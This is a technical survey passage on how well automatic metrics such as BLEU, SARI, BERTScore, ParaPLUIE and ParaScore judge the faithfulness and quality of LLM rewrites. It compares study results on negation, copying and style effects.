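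Edit distance, which counts the edits between the original and the rewrite and needs no reference, did as well as BLEU or better. With the splits included, closeness to the original by this measure had a correlation of 0.51 with meaning preservation. BLEU's ranking resembled the ranking by closeness, with a correlation of 0.82 without splits and 0.55 with them. BLEU still did worse than edit distance when the references contained splits. On 420 rewrites by systems that specialise in splitting, BLEU's sentence-level correlation with meaning preservation was 0.43, against 0.66 for edit distance. With eight references, iBLEU, a variant that lowers the score for resemblance to the original, ranked the systems no better than BLEU.

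BLEU correlates negatively with simplicity in Sulem and colleagues' test but positively, at 0.496, on Simplicity-DA, and differences between the tests could explain this. Simplicity-DA leaves out exact copies and includes many broken sentences, which both BLEU and people score low. Sulem and colleagues ranked whole systems and included the unchanged originals, which have a very high BLEU and no gain in simplicity. For individual rewrites by the splitting systems, they also found a positive correlation, though only 0.17.

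SARI had the opposite weakness. It correlated positively with simplicity (0.52 without splits, 0.26 with them) but negatively with meaning preservation (−0.86 and −0.72). In this data, the systems that changed the text least kept the most meaning, and SARI gives lower scores to systems that change little.

### Overlap scores on LLM rewrites

This evidence is old and comes from systems that LLMs have replaced, but the scores are still in use. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 text-generation papers published at four conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that BLEU and ROUGE, a similar score for summaries, persist as primary indicators, which they call "metric inertia". In a sample of 50 papers checked by hand, authors who used BLEU said which quality it was meant to measure in only 12% of cases,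 and the qualities they named varied from coherence to relevance.

Yang and colleagues examined only the four largest tasks separately, which excludes simplification and paraphrasing, but recent work on simplification shows the same habit. *LLM-Guided Planning and Summary-Based Scientific Text Simplification* (2025) reports both BLEU and SARI, but notes that BLEU tends to penalise useful edits that the reference lacks. *SimpCue* (2026) uses SARI as its primary metric and BLEU as a secondary one, and warns that good simplifications may differ from its single reference. *Aligning Sentence Simplification with ESL Learner's Proficiency for Language Acquisition* (2025) calls SARI the most common simplicity metric but uses two newer trained metrics instead.

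The PLABA shared task, in which teams rewrite medical abstracts in plain language for patients, shows how misleading the scores can be for LLM output. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 round, which had 400 test abstracts and four human-written references for each. Science writers rated the output for 40 of the abstracts on simplicity and accuracy. These are four of the seven systems they rated in their first round.

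| System | BLEU | SARI | Expert rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, instructions only | 28.95 | 35.90 | 92.82 |
| Llama 13B, trained on the task's examples | 58.50 | 44.69 | 91.87 |
| BART, an older model | 42.05 | 40.58 | 78.87 |
| BioBART, without training on the task | 30.30 | 34.47 | 20.40 |

GPT-3.5 and BioBART have nearly the same BLEU and SARI, but the experts rated GPT-3.5 best of the seven systems and BioBART worst. This is probably because GPT-3.5 had not seen the task's references and chose its own words, and good wording that differs from the references scores much like bad wording. Training the Llama model on rewrites in the style of the references raised its BLEU to twice that of GPT-3.5, but the experts did not rate it higher. Of the metrics that Ondov and colleagues tested, SARI and the sentence-splitting score SAMSA correlated worst with the experts' ratings.

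The choice of software can also change SARI scores. Ondov and colleagues computed SARI with the original program and with a popular version from the company Hugging Face. One team's Llama model scored 38.38 with the original program, which put it tenth of 16 entries, and 50.89 with the other, which put it first. SARI scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same program and references.

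For the 2024 round, the organisers wrote no references and spent the money on more human ratings instead. One team described its entry as having a "high sari score but mediocre quality sentences", and the raters ranked it last of 19.

### What the counts are good for

Overlap scores are still useful for measuring how much a model changed the text. Dahan and colleagues report BLEU and SARI for nine models, including GPT-5.4-Nano, and treat a high BLEU as a sign that the meaning was preserved. With GPT-3.5-Turbo on Wikipedia sentences, a single prompt to translate and simplify got a BLEU of 66.09 and a SARI of 39.18. Using one prompt to translate and a second to simplify got 51.89 and 42.86. Human raters also saw more simplification and more lost information with two prompts, so in this case the scores reflected the trade-off correctly. They did so because the second method edited more, and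 they would have moved in the same direction if the extra edits had been errors.

Self-BLEU and edit distance are also easy ways to detect copying. A simplifier whose output has a self-BLEU near 1 has changed almost nothing, whatever its other scores are. A low self-BLEU shows that a paraphrase uses new wording, as required. When a model is asked only to correct grammar, a large edit distance can show that it rewrote the whole message. A small edit distance doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since two substitutions were enough to extend the stroke drug's claimed benefit to every older patient.

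## Which changes of meaning do embedding similarity scores miss?

A small edit that reverses a claim often lowers an embedding score less than a faithful change of wording does. Embedding scores are designed to give credit for words that differ in form but are close in meaning, so they handle many faithful rewrites better than word-overlap scores, which penalise new words. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with word overlap using the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first shares more words with the reference, although only the second keeps its meaning.

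### BERTScore

An embedding model splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers called an embedding. The numbers depend on the rest of the sentence, so "bank" gets different numbers in "river bank" and "bank loan". BERTScore is named after BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, but it can also use embeddings from other models.

To compare two embeddings, BERTScore uses their *cosine*:

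cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers.

The comparison text can be a reference or the original. The calculation has four steps.

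1. Compute the cosine between every token of the rewrite and every token of the comparison text.
2. For each token of the rewrite, keep the highest cosine. The average of these is the precision, P.
3. For each token of the comparison text, keep the highest cosine. The average of these is the recall, R.
4. Combine the two: F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

An added claim tends to lower precision because its tokens have no close counterpart, and an omission tends to lower recall. A rewrite that only deletes words can still have near-perfect precision.

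A substitution affects both precision and recall, but often only slightly. The unfaithful stroke sentence, for example, replaces "may" with "will" and "some" with "all". If its ten unchanged words match their copies in the original at 0.98, and the two new words match the words they replaced at 0.80, its precision is (10 × 0.98 + 2 × 0.80) / 12 = 0.95. The faithful rewrite shares three words with the original. If those match at 0.90 and the other nine at 0.70, its precision is 0.75. These cosines are invented, but the ranking doesn't depend much on them. The unfaithful sentence would still score 0.82 even if "will" and "all" had a cosine of 0 with every word of the original.

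A cosine near 0 is also unlikely, because models learn embeddings from the contexts in which words occur. "May" and "will" fit into the same places in a sentence, as do "some" and "all", so their embeddings tend to be similar even though swapping them changes the claim. One wrong word directly affects a twelfth of the average in a 12-word sentence, but only a three-hundredth in a 300-word leaflet.

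BERTScore has an optional setting that gives more weight to rare words. This setting would probably make the score more likely to miss changes to words like "not", "may" and "some", since they are among the most common words in English and would count for less.

Embedding similarity scores can also miss changes in word order, because a token can match a counterpart anywhere in the other text. Every word of "flights from New York to Florida" also occurs in "flights from Florida to New York", so the score can drop only because context changes the words' embeddings.

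### One embedding for a whole text

The other common method gives each text a single embedding and compares the two embeddings by cosine similarity. This is quick, and all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that works this way, had more than 45 million downloads in August 2024. Its embedding has 384 numbers, whether the text is a short sentence or a paragraph.

Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, explain why a single embedding tends to lose negation and word order. Embedding models are mostly used to find texts on the same topic, so a sentence's embedding has to lie close to the embeddings of the things it mentions. The simplest way to do this is to make it roughly the sum of the embeddings of the sentence's parts. A sum is the same in any order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would get nearly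 the same embedding. Real models do not simply add up words, and the argument adapts a theory about models that link images with text, so it predicts a tendency to lose this information rather than a complete loss.

Ralev and colleagues then tested whether training could remove the tendency. They trained four embedding models to match questions with answers, once in the ordinary way and once with extra examples that taught the models to give less similar embeddings to sentences that differed by a negation, a swapped role or a reversed spatial relation. The extra examples clearly lowered the similarity of negated and spatially reversed sentences, but helped less clearly with swapped roles. They also made the models worse at finding relevant texts, by 8 to 9% for three small models and 40% for a larger one.

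They also tested a score that, like BERTScore, keeps only the best match for each token. It rated the altered sentences as nearly identical to the originals. A small neural network they trained on the full grid of cosine similarities between tokens separated the sentences much better, so keeping only the best matches discards information about meaning.

### What counts as a high score

A cosine of 0.9 sounds like 90% agreement, but unrelated texts can score far above 0. Zhang and colleagues measured this for BERTScore by pairing a million sentences at random with unrelated ones, for each language and model. They call the average score of these pairs the baseline, b, and offer a rescaled version:

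rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

Rescaling converts a raw similarity score s to (s − b) / (1 − b), where b is the typical score of an unrelated pair. A typical unrelated pair then scores about 0, and an exact copy scores 1. If b were 0.80, a raw score of 0.95 would become 0.75 and a raw score of 0.85 would become 0.25. Rescaling makes scores easier to interpret, but it cannot correct a wrong ranking of rewrites because it keeps their order the same.

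Text that ignores its input can also score well. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), a paper on reconstructing language from brain signals, describes fixed outputs that did not depend on the signal. These outputs got nearly every word wrong but still had comparatively high BERTScores, because common, fluent phrases resemble many references.

The scale also differs from one embedding model to the next. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six models on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with the ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 for one model and 0.19 for another. People rated 24.5% of the 1,379 test pairs at least 0.8, but the share with a cosine of at least 0.8 ranged from 17.5% to 84.5% across the models. The study of polished Arabic articles that treated a cosine above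 90% as proof of unchanged meaning would therefore need to show what 90% means for its own model.

As a remedy, Tacheny fits a function for each model that converts cosines into human ratings. On new pairs from the same collection, a converted score of 0.8 corresponded to a human rating of about 0.8 for every model. The converted scores did not match the ratings on two collections whose raters had followed other instructions. The function also never reverses the order of two pairs, so an unfaithful rewrite that scored above a faithful one will not fall below it.

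All six models ranked the pairs much as people did, with Spearman correlations between 0.81 and 0.86. But these pairs range from unrelated sentences to near-equivalents, and most rewrites by LLMs belong near the top of that range. As with simplicity ratings, much of a metric's correlation can come from the easy cases. To judge rewrites, researchers therefore need to compare their scores not only with those of unrelated texts and exact copies, but also with those of rewrites that people have judged faithful and rewrites that people have judged wrong.

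### Paraphrases and near-misses on one scale

Lemesle, Chevelu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Paraphrase Generation Evaluation Powered by an LLM*, using five sets of English sentence pairs that people had labelled as paraphrases or not. They compared the two sentences in each pair directly, without a reference.

The largest set comes from *PAWS* (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), which swapped words within sentences and also translated sentences into another language and back. Most of the resulting pairs share nearly all their words, whether or not they mean the same thing. Five people labelled each pair. A typical pair with different meanings reverses the direction of flights between New York and Florida.

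Two experts wrote another set of pairs that are obvious to people but hard for metrics. For example, "He can't take the joke" and "He can't take the joker" differ by one letter but mean different things. The experts also counted a question about what pregnancy feels like as a paraphrase of one about having "a bun in the oven", although the two share few words.

The table gives the average BERTScore in each set.

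| Source of the pairs | Number | Paraphrases | Not paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles (MRPC) | 5,801 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Swapped words (PAWS) | 8,000 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Older paraphrasing program (MCPG) | 146 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| LLMs | 578 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Two experts (HC) | 200 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

Paraphrases score higher on average in every set, but the gaps are small compared with the spread of scores. On PAWS, the gap is 0.03 and the standard deviation within each group is 0.04. For the LLM-written pairs, the gap is 0.06 and the standard deviations are 0.08 and 0.11.

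The differences in scores between datasets are a bigger problem. PAWS sentence pairs with different meanings average 0.91, while paraphrases by LLMs average 0.82. A researcher who accepted only rewrites scoring above 0.9 would keep many swapped-word errors and reject most of the faithful LLM paraphrases.

The cosine similarity from all-MiniLM-L6-v2 did little better, averaging 0.97 for PAWS paraphrases and 0.96 for the other PAWS pairs. It separated the experts' pairs more clearly, at 0.80 versus 0.63.

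Lemesle and colleagues suspected that these scores mainly track changes in wording. They correlated each score with edit distance, separately for pairs that people had labeled as paraphrases and for other pairs. A score of meaning should depend little on edit distance within either group. BERTScore's correlations ran from −0.55 to −0.86, so sentences that differed by fewer characters tended to score higher, even among pairs with the same label.

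Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on a different part of PAWS, which consists of questions. They measured the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen paraphrase pair scores higher than a randomly chosen pair that is not a paraphrase. Random guessing would give 0.5. BERTScore's AUC was 0.76 on ordinary question pairs and 0.69 on pairs with swapped words, while BLEU's fell from 0.71 to 0.53. BERTScore is therefore better than BLEU at detecting changes in word order, but its margin over chance still shrank by more than a quarter.

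### Asking a language model for "yes" or "no"

Lemesle and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't compare embeddings at all. *ParaPLUIE* puts the two sentences into a prompt that asks an LLM whether they mean the same thing. It then compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two possible answers:

ParaPLUIE = log (probability of "yes" / probability of "no")

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 and "no" a probability of 0.09, the ratio is 10 and the score is its natural logarithm, 2.3. If the probabilities are swapped, the score is −2.3. A score of 0 means that the model gives both answers the same probability, so 0 is a natural cutoff that doesn't require labelled data.

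Lemesle and colleagues tried three prompts with Mistral 7B Instruct, a model small enough to run on one graphics card. The first asks the question directly, the second lets the model answer freely and then summarise its answer in one word, and the third shows the model six solved examples first. They chose some of those examples because the model had got them wrong with the direct prompt.

The table shows the percentage of pairs that each method classified correctly. BERTScore uses the cutoff that worked best for each set, which a user could not know in advance, and ParaPLUIE uses a cutoff of 0. The last column shows results on a balanced mixture of all five sets.

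| Method | News | PAWS | Older program | LLMs | Experts | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common label | 67 | 56 | 69 | 79 | 50 | 50 |
| BERTScore | 73 | 64 | 84 | 80 | 57 | 64 |
| ParaPLUIE, direct question | 78 | 56 | 90 | 82 | 90 | 73 |
| ParaPLUIE, six examples | 75 | 75 | 90 | 79 | 86 | 77 |

On the mixture, plain edit distance reaches 61%, and BERTScore is only three points better. ParaPLUIE with six examples is 13 points better than BERTScore, and its scores correlate only weakly with edit distance (−0.25 to 0.04).

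The result is much weaker on LLM output. Someone who called every pair a paraphrase would be right 79% of the time, and no method in the table improves on that by more than three points. BERTScore's best cutoff is 0.61, which accepts 99% of the true paraphrases and most of the non-paraphrases. Mistral and Llama 2 produced these pairs, and Lemesle and colleagues suggest that the LLM used as a judge shares their flaws. The labels may also be part of the problem, since most pairs had only one human judge, and the pairs labeled as paraphrases include 181 that a judge called "mostly similar" rather than the same in meaning.

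ParaPLUIE also depends heavily on the prompt. Judging by its recall and precision on PAWS, the model approved about three-quarters of the pairs that people had rejected when it was given the direct question, and about a third when it was given the six examples. The examples' sentences come from the same two collections as the news and PAWS pairs, which may have helped on those sets, although the method also did well on the other sets. Lemesle and colleagues warn that small changes to the prompt can change the scores greatly. Mistral may also have learned from the news and PAWS pairs during training, which is one reason they tested it on three unpublished sets.

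### Negation, numbers and roles in newer embedding models

Embedding models have improved since BERT. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 show that the newer ones still have trouble with small edits, though to very different degrees.

In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) tested 29 embedding models on more than 13,000 sets of three sentences: an original, a true paraphrase and an altered version. A program made the altered version by turning the original into a graph of who does what to whom, changing one element and generating a new sentence from the graph. For example, the original "But you need to get somebody like Warren to do it" has the paraphrase "You should find someone similar to Warren to handle it", while the altered version only inserts "don't" before "need". A separate entailment model kept only the altered versions that clearly contradicted the original, and two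 people who checked 200 of them agreed that nearly all had a different meaning.

The table shows how often, across the models, the altered version scored at least as similar to the original as the paraphrase did.

| Change | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Replace a word with its opposite | 31% |
| Negate a statement | 29% |
| Swap two roles | 21% |
| Drop a detail | 10% |
| Replace a word with a more general one | 9% |

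Embedding models did much worse on paraphrases that reused fewer of the original's words. Li and colleagues tested them on paraphrases from PAWS, which reuse most of the original's words, and on paraphrases written by ChatGPT, which do not. On a combined score with a maximum of 1, the best model, sentence-t5-large, fell from 0.95 with PAWS to 0.80 with ChatGPT's paraphrases. A close relative of the popular MiniLM model fell from 0.92 to 0.56. The more a faithful LLM rewrite changes the original's wording, the more easily an unfaithful rewrite that changes few words can outscore it.

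Individual examples show that negation can have little effect on similarity scores. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a sentence about research grants, one saying that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose models place a sentence about polar bears and obesity closer to its negation than to a paraphrase that people rated 0.96 out of 1 for similarity.

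*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 13 embedding models distinguish numbers, using 1,000 financial questions, each with two possible answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the right answer is "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" and the wrong one gives Alice 5%. A model is correct if the right answer has the higher cosine similarity to the question. Average accuracy across 18 ways of writing the numbers was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Models built from LLMs averaged 56%, and older types averaged 51%. Accuracy was highest for numbers such as 0.5 and at chance for four-digit numbers.

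This test is harder than detecting a changed number, because the model must also place 20 above 15 and 5 below it. A model could fail it and still give a lower cosine to a rewrite that changes 20% to 5%. To be useful for evaluation, the cosine must fall further for that rewrite than for a faithful rewording.

Frias (2026) made that comparison in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, using short instructions from software and medicine. The instruction "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a version that began with "Administer" instead. Faithful rewrites in the same tests scored between 0.87 and 0.99. In one set, every rewrite that weakened "must" to "should" scored higher than every faithful rewrite, which gives an AUC of 0. In a second set, written in a separate session, the AUC was 0.125 for this change and 0.067 for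 changed quantities. The scores handled negation better, but the AUCs of about 0.44 were still slightly worse than chance.

Frias attributes this to how people write. Reversing an instruction usually means changing a word or two, while restating it faithfully replaces most of the words. In his main test, the typical reversal shared 72% of its vocabulary with the original, and the typical faithful restatement shared 6%. In all 180 comparisons of this kind, the faithful restatement changed the embedding more than the reversal.

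But when Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equal amounts of wording with the original, the two best models separated them well, with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90. Some others did well on one of his two tasks, but the model in the software he audited did no better than chance. So the better embeddings contain information about meaning, but wording affects the scores more and usually hides it. The test sets are small, with ten pairs for each combination of conditions, and one person labeled them, so the exact values could change.

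### When a large shift may be only a change of style

If faithful rewording lowers similarity, a researcher can also make the opposite mistake and read a change of style as a change of meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues used embeddings to measure how far LLMs change the meaning of student essays. They used 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021 and then revised after comments from an expert. They gave GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku the same first drafts and comments, with one of five instructions that ranged from correcting grammar to expanding the essay.

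Abdulhai and colleagues computed an embedding for every draft, mostly with the MiniLM model. They plotted the embeddings in two dimensions using *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, and drew an arrow from each first draft to its revision. The arrows for students' own revisions are short and point in many directions, while those for the models' revisions are long, point the same way and end in a region where no student's essay lies. The shifts were large even when the models were told to make only minimal edits. A second embedding model, from Google, gave the same pattern. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the models change what the essays mean.

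The same pattern could come from style. The models rewrote much more of the text than the students did. On a measure of how far word frequencies differ from the first draft, the students' revisions mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.3, while the general revisions by Claude Haiku averaged 0.476 and many by GPT-5-mini exceeded 0.7. In these general revisions, the models also cut pronouns by 40 to 60% and increased adjectives by 57 to 90%. These changes make an essay more formal and less personal, and a shared formal style would push all the embeddings in one direction. Since all the essays are about the same topic, style could also account for much of the variation on the chart.

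Lemesle and colleagues' results make this explanation plausible, because the MiniLM cosine fell as edit distance rose, even among sentence pairs with the same label. The effect may differ for whole essays, though. A direct test would make two more versions of each essay, one that adopts the models' style while people confirm that every claim is intact, and another that changes the claims but otherwise keeps the student's wording. If the first version moved the embedding as far as the LLM revisions did, the length of the arrows would not be evidence of changed meaning.

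Abdulhai and colleagues also have evidence that does not rest on embeddings. In a separate experiment, 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. In an LLM judge's ratings, essays by those who relied heavily on a chatbot were 69% more likely to stay neutral than essays by people without one. However, this result concerns text that a chatbot largely generated, not edits to a finished draft.

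The examples of edited essays are the clearest evidence of changed claims. While correcting the grammar of one student's essay, Claude Haiku reversed a comparison, dropped "perhaps", and added a condition the student had not set, that America will not be ready "until we can implement them efficiently". Deleting one hedge would barely move the embedding of a whole essay, and swapping "perks" and "cons" might not move it much either. Of the three models, Claude Haiku shifted the embeddings least in the general revisions, so a researcher who ranked the models by the size of that shift would have called it the most faithful.

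## When is the original a good yardstick, and when does it mislead?

The similarity scores in the previous section can compare a rewrite with either its original or a reference. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, say researchers do without references because references are expensive and, for some tasks, such as replying in a conversation, hard to write at all. For paraphrases there may be another reason, since comparing with the original often gives scores that agree better with people's judgments.

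### Original against reference

Shen and colleagues tested this on two sets of paraphrases that people had rated from 0 to 1 for overall quality. Twitter-Para has 761 English originals and 7,159 candidate paraphrases. BQ-Para has 550 Chinese originals with about ten candidates each, generated by the paraphrasing programs of the time. Every original has one reference. The researchers set aside a tenth of the data for tuning. On the rest, they used each metric to score the candidates once against the reference and once against the original, then computed the Pearson correlation between each set of scores and the human ratings.

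| Metric | Twitter-Para, reference | Twitter-Para, original | BQ-Para, reference | BQ-Para, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.119 | −0.113 | 0.127 | 0.109 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.271 | 0.292 | 0.229 | 0.264 |
| METEOR | 0.423 | 0.469 | n/a | n/a |
| BERTScore | 0.470 | 0.491 | 0.332 | 0.397 |
| BARTScore | 0.311 | 0.295 | 0.241 | 0.282 |

ROUGE-1 counts shared single words. METEOR also counts synonyms, but it relies on an English dictionary that has no Chinese counterpart here. BARTScore is the probability that the language model BART assigns to the rewrite when given the comparison text as input.

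The original was the better comparison text in 13 of 15 cases, counting variants that the table omits. The gains are small, though, and none of the correlations is high. Even a correlation of 0.491 leaves about three-quarters of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

### The distance effect

To find out why the original was a better yardstick than the reference, Shen and colleagues sorted the Twitter-Para candidates by edit distance from the reference and split them into four equal groups. Reference-based metrics agreed less with people as the distance grew, and the drop was sharpest in the farthest group. When they sorted the candidates by distance from the original instead, the reference-free metrics showed the same decline.

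Some of this decline could be restriction of range, if raters gave the most distant candidates more similar ratings than the rest.

A second comparison avoids part of this problem because it tests both kinds of score on the same candidates. Shen and colleagues divided each set into candidates closer in wording to the reference and those closer to the original. The table gives the correlations for BERTScore.

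| Candidates | Share of the set | Scored against the reference | Scored against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter-Para, closer to the reference | 46.4% | 0.284 | 0.191 |
| Twitter-Para, closer to the original | 53.6% | 0.162 | 0.277 |
| BQ-Para, closer to the reference | 15.7% | 0.404 | 0.400 |
| BQ-Para, closer to the original | 84.3% | 0.319 | 0.417 |

Whichever text was closer to the candidate, the original or the reference, was the better yardstick every time, although on BQ-Para the difference was negligible for candidates near the reference. The original was better overall mainly because most candidates were closer to it. This is to be expected of rewrites in general, because a program and a human editor starting from the same sentence will usually each keep some of it but have no reason to choose the same new words.

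The advantage could disappear for a model that has learned to imitate the references, as the Llama 13B model did in the PLABA task on medical abstracts. By Shen and colleagues' explanation, comparing the model's output with the references would then become more informative.

LLM rewrites often change most of the words, and both yardsticks are weak for such rewrites. In the five sets of sentence pairs that Lemesle and colleagues compared, paraphrases written by LLMs had an average character-level edit distance of 0.49 from their originals, compared with 0.38 for paraphrases in news articles, 0.22 for those from an older program and 0.20 for the PAWS pairs with swapped words. A metric's correlation on candidates that stay close to the original is therefore weak evidence of how well it judges a model that rewrites freely.

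Similarity scores can mislead even for a light polish, which stays close to the original, because the distance effect applies to ordinary paraphrases. Small changes of wording are mostly harmless in those, but a light polish can include edits such as changing "may" to "will".

### Why an exact copy wins

An exact copy matches every token of the original perfectly, so its BERTScore against the original is 1 and no real paraphrase can score higher. People would reject the copy as a paraphrase, so the metric differs most from human ratings on the output that is easiest to produce.

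Shen and colleagues examined how much this matters by looking for pairs of candidate rewrites of the same original that differed clearly in either meaning or wording but hardly at all in the other. They measured wording by edit distance and closeness in meaning by SimCSE, an embedding model.

- *Similar wording, different closeness in meaning.* In 583 such pairs from Twitter-Para, the difference in BERTScore had a correlation of 0.785 with the difference in human ratings. For BLEU it was 0.067. The result flatters BERTScore somewhat, because another embedding model selected the pairs.
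- *Similar closeness in meaning, different wording.* Here the result depended on whether one of the two candidates was almost a copy. If its edit distance from the original was 0.35 or less, people clearly preferred the candidate with more new wording (a correlation of 0.635 in 192 pairs). If both candidates were farther away, they had no preference (0.021 in 3,876 pairs).

In the 192 pairs that included a near-copy, BERTScore had a correlation of −0.424 with the ratings, so it tended to give the higher score to the candidate that people liked less. In one original, language processing is "a potential research field". A candidate that changed only "potential" to "promising" got a human rating of 0.4, while two candidates at distances of 0.53 and 0.79 from the original both got 1.0.

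### ParaScore

*ParaScore* adds a term for new wording that follows this pattern:

ParaScore = max(similarity to the original, similarity to the reference) + ω × D

The reference-free version drops the reference:

ParaScore.Free = similarity to the original + ω × D

The similarity is BERTScore, and ω is a weight. D depends on d, the edit distance from the original on its scale from 0 to 1:

- if d is at most 0.35, D = d × (1.35 / 0.35) − 1
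- if d is more than 0.35, D = 0.35

D is −1 for an exact copy and rises linearly to 0.35 as the rewrite differs more from the original. It then stays at 0.35, so further changes do not raise it.

In the stroke example, the unfaithful rewrite has a d of 2/12, so D is 2/12 × 3.86 − 1, or about −0.36. The faithful rewrite has a d of 0.92, so D is 0.35. The table combines these values with the invented similarities from the previous section, using two possible weights.

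| Version | Similarity | D | Score if ω = 0.2 | Score if ω = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Unfaithful rewrite | 0.95 | −0.36 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Faithful rewrite | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

With either weight the copy comes last, as it should. The faithful rewrite beats the unfaithful one only if ω is above about 0.28. (The distances that Shen and colleagues print for their own examples fit a count of characters. Counted that way, D for the unfaithful rewrite would be about −0.50, and the order of the three values of D would not change.)

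Shen and colleagues tested the formula by adding copies of a fifth of the originals to each set as extra candidates, which they rated 0.

| Metric | Twitter-Para | Twitter-Para with copies | BQ-Para | BQ-Para with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore against the original | 0.491 | 0.316 | 0.397 | 0.230 |
| ParaScore without a reference | 0.492 | 0.496 | 0.398 | 0.487 |
| ParaScore with a reference | 0.522 | 0.527 | 0.492 | 0.510 |

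The new term works as intended, since ParaScore still performs well when copies are added and BERTScore does not. Without the added copies, the reference-free version of ParaScore is better than plain BERTScore by only 0.001. Shen and colleagues think this is because the original sets give too little weight to new wording, and they concede that adding copies is an artificial way to correct that. They also took the 0.35 threshold from the same two collections they used to test the formula.

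The cutoff in D also matters. When the credit for new wording could rise without limit, the correlation on Twitter-Para with copies fell from 0.527 to 0.358, hardly better than the 0.349 with no such credit.

### What the correction leaves untouched

ParaScore has no term that measures whether a rewrite is faithful to the original. Suppose a model writes "For all elderly people, the medicine will make a stroke less likely." This sentence has the same two errors as the unfaithful rewrite, but it uses the words of the faithful one. It is 11 edits from the original, so D is again 0.35, and its similarity would be close to that of the faithful rewrite. In the example above, a higher weight put the faithful rewrite first because it had more new words, but an unfaithful rewrite can have just as many.

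ParaScore's correction often has no effect on how it ranks free LLM rewrites. Once d passes 0.35, D is the same for every rewrite, so the ranking matches BERTScore's. Most of the LLM-written pairs in Lemesle and colleagues' data are probably past that point, and ParaScore and BERTScore have the same average on those pairs to two decimals.

The correction hurt performance on PAWS. ParaScore averaged 0.92 both for pairs with the same meaning and for pairs with different meanings. Its best accuracy was 56%, no better than rejecting every pair and below BERTScore's 64%. This is probably because true paraphrases in PAWS change less of the text than false ones (0.20 against 0.32 on average). At those distances, D is −0.23 for the true paraphrases and +0.23 for the false ones. The test is a little unfair to ParaScore, since the PAWS labels concern only meaning and ParaScore is also supposed to reward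 new wording.

The formula suits only paraphrasing. A user who asks for a grammar check wants few changes, but ParaScore would give a lower score to a model that fixed only one comma. It is still used as a general tool, though. *AutoMetrics* includes the reference-free version in its library of ready-made metrics and describes it as a balance between meaning preservation and surface rewriting.

### Metrics that follow copying and length

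The copy problem is easy to see because the score is a plain similarity. A trained metric can have a similar weakness that shows up only when someone looks for it. Durmus and colleagues called a feature of a text a *spurious correlate* if it correlates with human ratings in the test data but would not in data chosen to separate the two. For example, if a test of chatbot replies contained only professional writing and ungrammatical nonsense, a grammar checker's scores would correlate very well with human ratings, even though it doesn't check whether a reply answers the question.

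They first studied FactCC and DAE, two faithfulness metrics that use trained models to estimate whether an article entails its summary. Using human ratings of summaries by 16 systems, they compared these metrics with *density*, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from the article. In the stroke example, the unfaithful rewrite copies passages of two, six and two words, an average of 3.3, while the faithful rewrite copies only single words.

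| Metric | Correlation with people | Correlation with density |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

Density on its own agreed with people about as well as DAE did and significantly better than FactCC.

For chatbot replies, the trained metrics were compared with length and perplexity, neither of which depends on what the other person said. On one of three datasets, a simple combination of length and perplexity agreed with human judgments significantly better than every trained metric did. On the other two, the best simple feature did about as well as the best trained metric. For replies that were supposed to be based on a Wikipedia article, word overlap with the article did better than both trained metrics.

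These correlations do not prove that the trained metrics rely on copying. A summary that copies whole sentences usually is faithful, so even a perfect measure of faithfulness would correlate with density. Durmus and colleagues therefore counted how often each metric put two systems in the same order as people did, first for all pairs and then only among systems that copied little and had high human ratings for faithfulness, where copying is no guide to faithfulness.

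| Metric | All pairs of systems | Faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Adversarially trained metric | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Among the better systems, the two trained metrics did worse than guessing, which would get 50%. Those systems are close in quality, and human ratings may not order them reliably either, but noise alone would push the figure towards 50%, not below it.

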